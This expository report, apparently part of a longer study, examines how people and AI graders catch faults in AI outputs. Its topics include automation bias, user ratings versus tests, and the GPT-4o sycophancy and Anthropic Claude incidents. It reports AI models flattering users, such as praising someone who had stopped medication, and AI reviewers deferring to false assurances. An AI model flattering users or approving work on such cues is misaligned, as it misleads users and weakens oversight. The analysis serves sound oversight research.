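An organisation can tell reviewers which outputs to check most closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in the earlier trial, each diagnosed six patients and could consult ChatGPT (this time GPT-5.1), and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

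In *Mitigating Automation Bias*, physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The two trials used different models and compared different things, so we can't conclude that the cues recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. This trial also tested both cues together, so the benefit might have come from either.

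A traffic light shows reviewers an AI grader's verdict as red or green, so it repeats the grader's mistakes. Suppose a clinic's reviewer catches a third of faulty drafts without help. With a light, she catches 70% of the faulty drafts marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because green reassures her. If the light turns red for 70% of the faulty drafts, she catches 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55% of them. If it turns red for only 20%, she catches 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30%, slightly fewer than without the light. These figures are invented, but a grader that detects only a fifth of the faults is realistic, since *Catching One in Five* described one.

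The deliberate errors in the trial may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot. When a model makes an unintended mistake, others trained on similar material might make the same mistake and give it a green light. A clinic that wants to use such a light should first test it on real faults from its own drafts.

### Explanations

If reviewers could see the AI's reasoning, they might notice where it goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, including any mistakes it had made:

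| Format | Accuracy of the AI itself | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

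Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column only weakly supports this conclusion, because radiologists who saw the full reasoning repeated the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which may explain some of the gain. Among patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, though the researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the AI made the most difference. The advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was correct. So the reasoning may help somewhat, but part of the 12.2-point gain probably comes from better advice rather than better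 checking.

The result for the list of five diagnoses is more surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early, yet the radiologists adopted the AI's wrong first choice in most cases. A ranked list may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives. The patients whom the AI got wrong in this format may also have been hard for people to diagnose, and a radiologist who makes the same mistake independently counts as having followed the AI.

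*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians. The benefit was much smaller when the model's answers were biased, and adding its reasoning did not restore it. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion, and a reviewer who doesn't know enough to reject the conclusion may not know enough to reject the argument either.

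### Training, experience and time

The physicians in both of Qazi and colleagues' trials had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, and wrong AI advice still misled them, so a course of that length is not enough to prevent automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but neither trial included any, so the trials don't show whether the course helped.

Experience in the field itself seems to offer more protection, although the evidence is inconsistent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI but only 23.3% of the time with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0%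 to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it did not change. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, so the exact percentages mean little, but among the pathology experts, too, those with more professional experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement relied less on the AI.

Even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were misled. An organisation can reasonably give its hardest reviews to senior staff, but it shouldn't assume that they will catch everything. Their skill may also decline if they use AI routinely. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopy examined patients without it. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the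 doctors' skill did decline, a hospital that relies on its doctors to check the AI is slowly losing the skill they need to do so.

More time should help reviewers catch more faults, but the evidence is limited. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Experts did not abandon correct answers more often under the limit, but when they did, their new answers were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI's estimates under the limit. The paper also cites one study that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less.

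Removing a tight deadline is also different from extending an ordinary one. The physicians in Pakistan averaged 12.5 minutes per patient, far longer than most clinicians can spend on a portal message, and many of them still followed the wrong advice. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for something the draft leaves out. How long a check should take also depends on how much harm a missed fault could do.

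Any of these remedies could also make reviewers too suspicious. The radiology societies' statement warns of the opposite error of rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. A reviewer who rewrites every draft will catch more faults, but the clinic would then have little reason to use AI. Experiments on remedies should therefore report how reviewers treat sound outputs as well as faulty ones.

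### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

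The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question it, and they were free to ignore every recommendation. Those studied by Biro and colleagues could change any word of any draft. Both groups had the knowledge or the authority that Article 14 calls for, but they still missed faults. The article does not say what share of faults an overseer has to catch, so an organisation could satisfy its wording with a reviewer who misses two thirds of them. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

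Under the law, oversight is also meant to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. None of the experiments above planted a discriminatory recommendation, so we can't tell from their results how many of those a reviewer would catch. The share is probably lower, because a reviewer can spot a misspelled medicine in a single output, while a discriminatory recommendation may look reasonable until someone compares it with the recommendations for other people.

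Suppose a hospital tool recommends extra nursing visits for 60% of the patients in one group and 40% of equally ill patients in another. A nurse who reviews one refusal sees a moderately ill patient and a recommendation that many colleagues would accept. Even if she remembers her last 20 patients, ten from each group, she could not distinguish the 20-point gap from chance, which alone would typically produce a difference of about 22 points. With 100 patients from each group, the typical chance difference falls to about 7 points, and the gap becomes hard to attribute to chance.

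Sánchez describes a similar limit in a hospital model that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians at the bedside can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient's condition, but the model's poor performance across patients as a group went unnoticed in routine use until an outside evaluation found it. For the nursing visits, the hospital would need someone to collect a few hundred recommendations, whether or not a nurse had approved them, and compare equally ill patients from the two groups.

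## What does user feedback add, and what if it contradicts the tests?

When a clinician sends a faulty draft, the patient is the next person who could notice the error. Users see far more outputs than any reviewer, and they know things about their own situation that no tester does. But most users never report anything, and those who do are often judging something other than whether the answer was right.

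Their feedback reaches an organisation in four forms:

| Signal | Who produces it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Users who bother to click | Whether they liked the answer | People can like a wrong answer |
| Complaints | Users annoyed enough to write | What went wrong, in the user's own words | A fault that users don't notice produces none |
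| Behaviour, such as edits, discarded drafts and repeated questions | Everyone who uses the product | What people did with the output | The same action can have several causes |
| A/B tests | Randomly chosen users | Whether a new version changed any of the other signals | They cover only what the company measures |

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the version itself. But the average can still hide a serious fault. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 70% of the conversations they rate. With a new version, that rate falls to 30% in the 1% of conversations where people ask about a personal crisis, and rises to 72% in the other 99%. The overall rate is 71.6%, so the new version wins the test.

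### Who responds, and what they can judge

The people who rate an answer are not a random sample of those who read it. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 conversations go well and 1% of those users click thumbs up, while 5% of the 500 dissatisfied users click thumbs down. The company receives 95 positive ratings and 25 negative ones, so 79% of ratings are positive, although 95% of the conversations went well. If a redesigned button then doubles the share of dissatisfied users who click, the share of positive ratings drops to 66% without any change in the answers.

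The mix of raters can also shift over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They point out that as models improve, people have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common.

Users can judge some outputs better than others, depending on the task. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The patient with the swollen calf can judge whether the reply was clear and kind, but she asked because she didn't know whether the swelling was dangerous. Even if it is dangerous, she may give a thumbs up to the reply that tells her to keep her leg raised.

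Experts can't always stand in for users either. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated AI-drafted replies above those of health professionals for communication style and empathy. But the AI replies were longer and harder to read, which matters more to a patient than to a physician.

### Liking an answer that is wrong

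Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate an assistant was with how much people liked it. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The baseline version got no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the "soft" flatterer to look for reasons the user might be right, and the "hard" flatterer to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

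All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, with 53% to 54% correct. The researchers then used a different set of questions and repeatedly challenged the model's answers by arguing for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales:

| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
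|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 points higher |
| Soft flatterer | 44.7% | 0.47 points higher |
| Hard flatterer | 8.7% | 0.52 points higher |

People were less satisfied with the most accurate version than with any other, and they also found it less respectful. They rated the other three versions similarly, although accuracy under pressure ranged from 60% to 9%. A company that chose by satisfaction alone would have rejected the objective version and had little reason to prefer the baseline to the hard flatterer.

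The study does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants were discussing matters of opinion, not rating the factual errors that the other test had exposed. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not just how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. When another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written, an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

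*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar preference. Participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more, although the study also found that such answers could harm their judgement.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in real use. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among rated conversations, all three types received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

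When conversations contained signs that harm had already occurred, users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted on the AI's words or moral judgements gave much lower ones, and many expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that the user has recognised, but people who believe something false usually don't know it. Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings cover whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

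Some users notice flattery and object to it. About 1.29% of the online discussions analyzed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) described a loss of trust, because praise from an assistant that praises everything is worthless. Other users valued the emotional support.

Users may even complain about losing a model that reviewers have reason to distrust. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes users so attached to GPT-4o that they tried to recreate it. Their distress is evidence that they lost something they valued, but not that its answers were accurate.

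Companies can get more from complaints by checking them and turning them into tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and reported that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous model. Such a test set includes realistic problems the company might never have invented, but it leaves out errors that users believed and therefore didn't flag.

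### What an unused draft means

Behaviour logs cover everyone, including people who never rate an output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to study 75 health professionals in New York over about ten months. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI drafts, which might suggest that four out of five were poor.

But a clinician may ignore a draft because it is wrong or too long, or because she has already decided to phone the patient. The system also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and an unused draft isn't evidence of a fault if the patient wrote only to say thank you.

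The figure also depends on which drafts the researchers count. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* defines it as the percentage of times clinicians chose "Start with Draft" when shown a draft. Suppose the system drafts replies to 1,000 messages, clinicians reply to 200 of them, and they start from the draft in 19.4% of those replies. They have used about 39 drafts, or 4% of those the system wrote.

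Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A nurse's assistant might therefore use an accurate draft that a physician would discard.

A clinician's use of a draft is also ambiguous feedback. Choosing "Start with Draft" records how a reply began, but the clinician may have rewritten every sentence or sent a serious error unchanged, as many physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch, but clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have done so for the easier messages.

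Behaviour and opinion can also conflict. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point, but they spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that evaluators often rated AI replies at least as highly as clinicians' own, but clinicians in live pilots used few of them.

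Discarded drafts still provide some information. In the Stanford data, the AI grader found more than twice as many errors in them as in the drafts clinicians used. A clinic could learn more by asking for a reason whenever someone discards a draft, with separate buttons for "wrong", "too long" and "no reply needed". It could also have someone read a random sample of both used and discarded drafts.

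### How a real fault hides among complaints

Suppose an AI assistant handles a million sessions a week and users complain about 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A new bug affects 2% of sessions and raises the complaint rate in those sessions to 5%. The 20,000 affected sessions would normally produce 100 complaints but now produce 1,000, so the weekly total rises from 5,000 to 5,900.

That is an 18% increase. If the total often varies by 15% from week to week, the increase is hard to distinguish from normal variation, even though complaints in the affected sessions have risen tenfold.

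Chance alone would move a total of 5,000 complaints by only about 70. The rest of the variation comes from events such as outages, price changes and news stories, so it doesn't shrink as the number of users grows.

A steady 18% rise becomes much easier to see after four weeks, because the four-week average typically varies by about 7.5% if the weekly variations are independent. But by then, the bug has affected 80,000 sessions. The company can find it sooner by sorting complaints by software version, server or type of session, if the grouping separates the affected sessions from the rest.

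A gradual release avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a random 5% of sessions, or 50,000 out of a million, get the new software first. Those sessions would normally produce 250 complaints a week, but with the bug they would produce about 295. Chance would typically move that number by only about 16, and a news story or outage would affect the other 95% of sessions too. Comparing the two groups can therefore reveal a fault that is hard to see in the overall total.

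### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trusted favourable user ratings over the doubts of some expert testers and launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

User ratings influenced the update twice. OpenAI first added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It then used thumbs ratings in the A/B test. These ratings were a poor independent check because a model trained partly to win users' approval was likely to get it.

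The testers were right that something was wrong but hadn't identified what it was. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had not told them to look for flattery, though its published rules for its models discouraged it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other monitoring that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the answers users reported. In one, ChatGPT told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them.

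User feedback therefore misled OpenAI before the launch and helped correct the mistake afterward. One possible reason is that people in the A/B test rated answers to their own questions, whereas after the launch they could also read ChatGPT's answers to strangers. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that flattery results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer.

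### Three infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's problems later that year came from the systems that run its models. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. Later that month, one new bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and another sometimes made a model skip the most likely next word.

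Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had grown more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations hadn't detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The users were right, and the company had relied too much on tests that weren't sensitive enough.

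The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. With the invented complaint rates above, a fault that size would add 360 complaints a week to the usual 5,000, well within normal variation. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour the error affected 16% of requests. If that rate lasted a week, the week's complaints would more than double. Actual complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change.

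The complaints were also confusing because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, while other users saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. A detailed report therefore alerts the company and can give engineers an example to examine.

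### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next spring, three changes to Claude Code produced a similar mix of complaints. Anthropic made the first on 4 March, lowering the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had complained that the assistant thought for so long that it seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits.

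Other users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. People often keep a default without thinking about it, so this may not have meant they were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting.

The second change introduced the bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. Every check before release had missed it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them, a display change, hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic believes the bug also explains users' complaints that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which had looked like a separate problem.

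The third was the instruction to keep replies short, which Anthropic introduced on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April.

Before Anthropic explained this, users tried to find the cause themselves. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude Code had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden part of the reasoning without reducing it. Users can measure a change in behaviour carefully and still misidentify its cause.

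The time each correction took varied widely:

| Problem | Signal that was right | What outweighed or delayed it | Days until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Some expert testers | Test sets and A/B results | 5 |
| Requests sent to wrong servers | User complaints | Evaluations that missed the fault | 30 for the fix, up to 44 on all platforms |
| Stray characters in answers | User complaints | Confusion with the other bugs | 8 |
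| Likely words skipped | User complaints | Confusion with the other bugs | About 10 to 18, depending on the model |
| Less reasoning by default | Complaints about quality | Internal tests and complaints about delays | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | User complaints | Code reviews, tests and staff use | 15 |
| Replies too short | User complaints, then a broader test | Weeks of narrower testing | 4 |

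OpenAI could act quickly because its fault was easy to recognise from a single answer and the previous version was available. The correction in the last row took only four days, probably partly because Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the change.

### Which signal should win?

The two companies responded differently. OpenAI now allows testers' impressions to block a launch even if the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for flattery and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch.

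Anthropic mainly tried to make its tests more sensitive. After the 2025 bugs, it developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. After the Claude Code problems, it promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the product's standing instructions and said more of its staff would use the exact public version. Changes that might make the model less capable will also have a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

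Neither of Anthropic's lists includes a rule for reversing a change when complaints rise but every test looks fine. The 2025 improvements in the first list didn't prevent a similar failure about six months later, when Anthropic's evaluations again did not initially reproduce the problems users reported. The causes were different, so those improvements may still have worked for the faults they were designed to catch.

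One objection to OpenAI's rule is that letting subjective concerns block a launch invites arbitrary vetoes. A tester who says a model feels wrong may not be able to say what would change her mind, which leaves developers with nothing specific to fix. Someone who simply liked the old style could also hold up a better model. Lambert partly shares this concern, writing that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky" and noting that slightly odd models are common. But Lambert also thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on its data, and quotes Jeff Bezos's view that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.

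The objection has some force. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those and about 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings are correct, so a permanent veto would block 19 good updates to stop 4 bad ones. If a warning instead delays an update for a week while someone investigates, the company can still release the good ones. The delays would total 23 weeks per 100 updates, which may be reasonable when a bad update could reach hundreds of millions of people.

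The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues for a middle course in which the testers have a collective veto and the company has to persuade them before launching. At a minimum, the company would have to find out why the model felt wrong to them. OpenAI might have done that fairly quickly in April 2025, since Georgetown Law lists public test sets for flattery, but someone would first have had to suspect flattery when the testers were complaining about tone.

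A company can also make such vetoes less arbitrary by having testers write down their concerns separately, with an example conversation for each, before discussing them. It could then record every warning and its outcome to learn how often its testers are right.

When complaints contradict the tests, it makes sense to weigh them by what the people complaining can judge. Programmers who say that an assistant has forgotten what it was doing are describing something they can see, so their reports deserve an investigation even when the tests look good. Users who say that a new model is less supportive may also be right, but their reports can't settle whether the old model's advice was sound. A fixed ranking would work badly. OpenAI might have to bring back any model that enough people missed if complaints always took priority, and Anthropic would have taken even longer to find its bugs if it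 had always trusted its tests over complaints.

### What company postmortems leave out

Most of the evidence in these three cases comes from the companies that made the mistakes. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI had also not disclosed who approved the update or what scores it needed to pass.

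Anthropic's accounts are more detailed, but outsiders can't fully check them either. In the log analysis that Nolan describes, the decline runs from late February into early March, but the first change in Anthropic's account was on 4 March. The analysis may have been partly wrong, as Cherny suggested, or something else may have contributed to the decline. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic denies that it reduces quality to cope with demand, and says it lowered the default reasoning to shorten waits and help users stay within their limits.

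The published cases are also a selective sample. Companies usually write a postmortem after a fault has passed review and users have noticed it. They rarely describe faults that were caught in review, although OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. Faults that nobody noticed don't appear at all. Readers therefore can't tell from the published cases what share of faults each signal catches, or how often it raises a false alarm. OpenAI has described one launch in which its testers' doubts were right. If the same testers had had similar doubts about a dozen launches that went well, the public would probably never have heard about it.

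## Do several checks together catch more than one?

Two checks usually catch more faults than one, but often fewer than a simple calculation suggests. If each check misses 40% of faults and their misses are independent, the second misses 40% of the faults that get past the first, so together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. At the clinic with 300 faulty drafts among 10,000, a second reviewer would then cut the number of faulty drafts missed from 120 to 48.

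This multiplication rule usually fails because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Either of two clinicians would easily spot a reply addressed to the wrong patient, but both may overlook a missing warning about a blood clot.

### Faults that every reviewer finds hard

Suppose half of the faults are easy to catch and half are hard. A check that misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones still misses 40% overall. Two such checks together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy faults and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. At the clinic, 75 faulty drafts would get past both checks instead of the predicted 48.

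The second check does worse because the first has already removed most of the easy faults. Of the 120 faulty drafts that get past the first reviewer, 105 are hard. The second reviewer is as skilled as the first but misses 75 of the 120, or 62.5%. A third reviewer would still miss about 52, while the multiplication rule predicts 19.

Eckhardt and Lee described this problem in 1985 for a different purpose. Engineers were having several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would not all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even versions written independently will fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, because some inputs are difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller then extended the model to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Littlewood, Popov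 and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to the search for faults. For two checks, A and B:

joint miss rate = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether A and B tend to miss the same faults. For each fault, A's miss rate minus A's average is multiplied by the same difference for B, and the covariance is the average of these products over all the faults. In the example, both checks are 0.3 below their average on easy faults and 0.3 above it on hard ones. The product is 0.09 in both cases, so the covariance is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

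If A and B are the same kind of check, the covariance can't be negative. Repeating a check therefore never catches more faults than the multiplication rule predicts, and it catches as many only if every fault is equally hard to find. Two different kinds of check can catch more. If B misses 70% of the faults that are easy for A to catch and 10% of those that are hard for A, the covariance is −0.09 and the two checks together miss only 7%.

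Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Of the students who took part, 27 looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another got past 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. From these miss rates, the researchers calculated how many faults each pair of checks would leave:

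| Pair of checks | Share of faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Two tests | 30.6% |
| Two code readings | 24.4% |
| One of each | 18.9% |
| One of each, according to the multiplication rule | 20.6% |

Combining one reading with one test worked best, even though testing was the weaker method. But the gain over the multiplication rule was small and came entirely from one of the two programs. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, but one reading and one test still left fewer faults than two readings or two tests. There were only 16 faults in total, so the exact figures are not reliable.

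Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two readings would leave as many faults as two tests, one reading and one test will always leave fewer, unless exactly the same faults are hard to find with both methods. But when one method is much better than the other, using the better one twice can leave fewer faults than using each once.

### Is a second AI model a different kind of check?

The cheapest way for most organisations to add a check is to run another AI grader. But different models may do badly on the same cases, which is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested their idea by running 48 AI-written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

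The overlap may be worse when a model checks its own code, because it may have the same blind spots in both roles. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's formula to this case.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how well reviewers found 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by that company's strongest model, GPT-5.4, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work, so a weak second model won't necessarily help just because a different company made it.

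Other evidence on how much models' mistakes overlap is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading graders and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was too strict, often treating optional steps as requirements, while the other two sometimes accepted work with steps missing. A strict grader and a lenient one will make different mistakes, but they may still miss the same faults. To find out whether they do, an organisation has to compare only the faulty outputs that each grader accepted.

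Song cites less encouraging results from an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, they would do so about 33% of the time by chance. The more accurate models also had more similar errors, so graders could share more of their mistakes as they improve.

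When two graders miss the same fault, they may share a weakness, or the fault may simply be hard to catch. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) distinguishes these cases by looking at how often other models fail on the same task. A shared miss is unsurprising when nearly every model fails. If nearly all the others succeed, the two graders probably share a weakness, and replacing one of them should help.

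### One hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

| Reviewer | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Worst single system (Reviewer3, a commercial tool) | 30 |
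| Best single system (GPT-5.5) | 71 |
| All the general-purpose models together | 91 |
| All systems together | 93 |

Pooling the systems' results caught 22 errors that the best system alone had missed. The gain came from using different systems, since running the same model three times found nothing new.

The combined result is still far below what the multiplication rule predicts. In Litvak's results, all 11 systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

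All seven were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured, along with the details of whether they had registered their plans in advance, and no system flagged either omission. The draft about the swollen calf also leaves something out, so a clinic could have several models check it for errors and still send it, unless the models have a rubric listing what it should contain.

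The 93 does not account for false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, while all 11 systems together made 3,641, including duplicates. To catch those 22 extra errors, someone would have to sort through about seven times as many comments, and nobody knows how many of them are correct. An AI grader decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

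### How one check can weaken the next

The covariance formula assumes that the second reviewer looks for a given fault in the same way regardless of what the first reviewer concluded. But an AI grader's approval can make a clinician less careful, much as a green light beside a recommendation can.

If the grader catches half of the faulty drafts and the clinician catches 60% of the rest, together they miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the faulty drafts. If she catches only 20% of the rest, they miss 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, the same share as when she worked alone.

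AI reviewers can defer to each other in the same way. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in C and C++ code and gave them notes from a static analyser. Some notes were deliberately false, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm). The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

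False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. An assurance gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The analyser's true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance.

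Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. It worked better to have a model first check each note against the code on its own, then show the auditor which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

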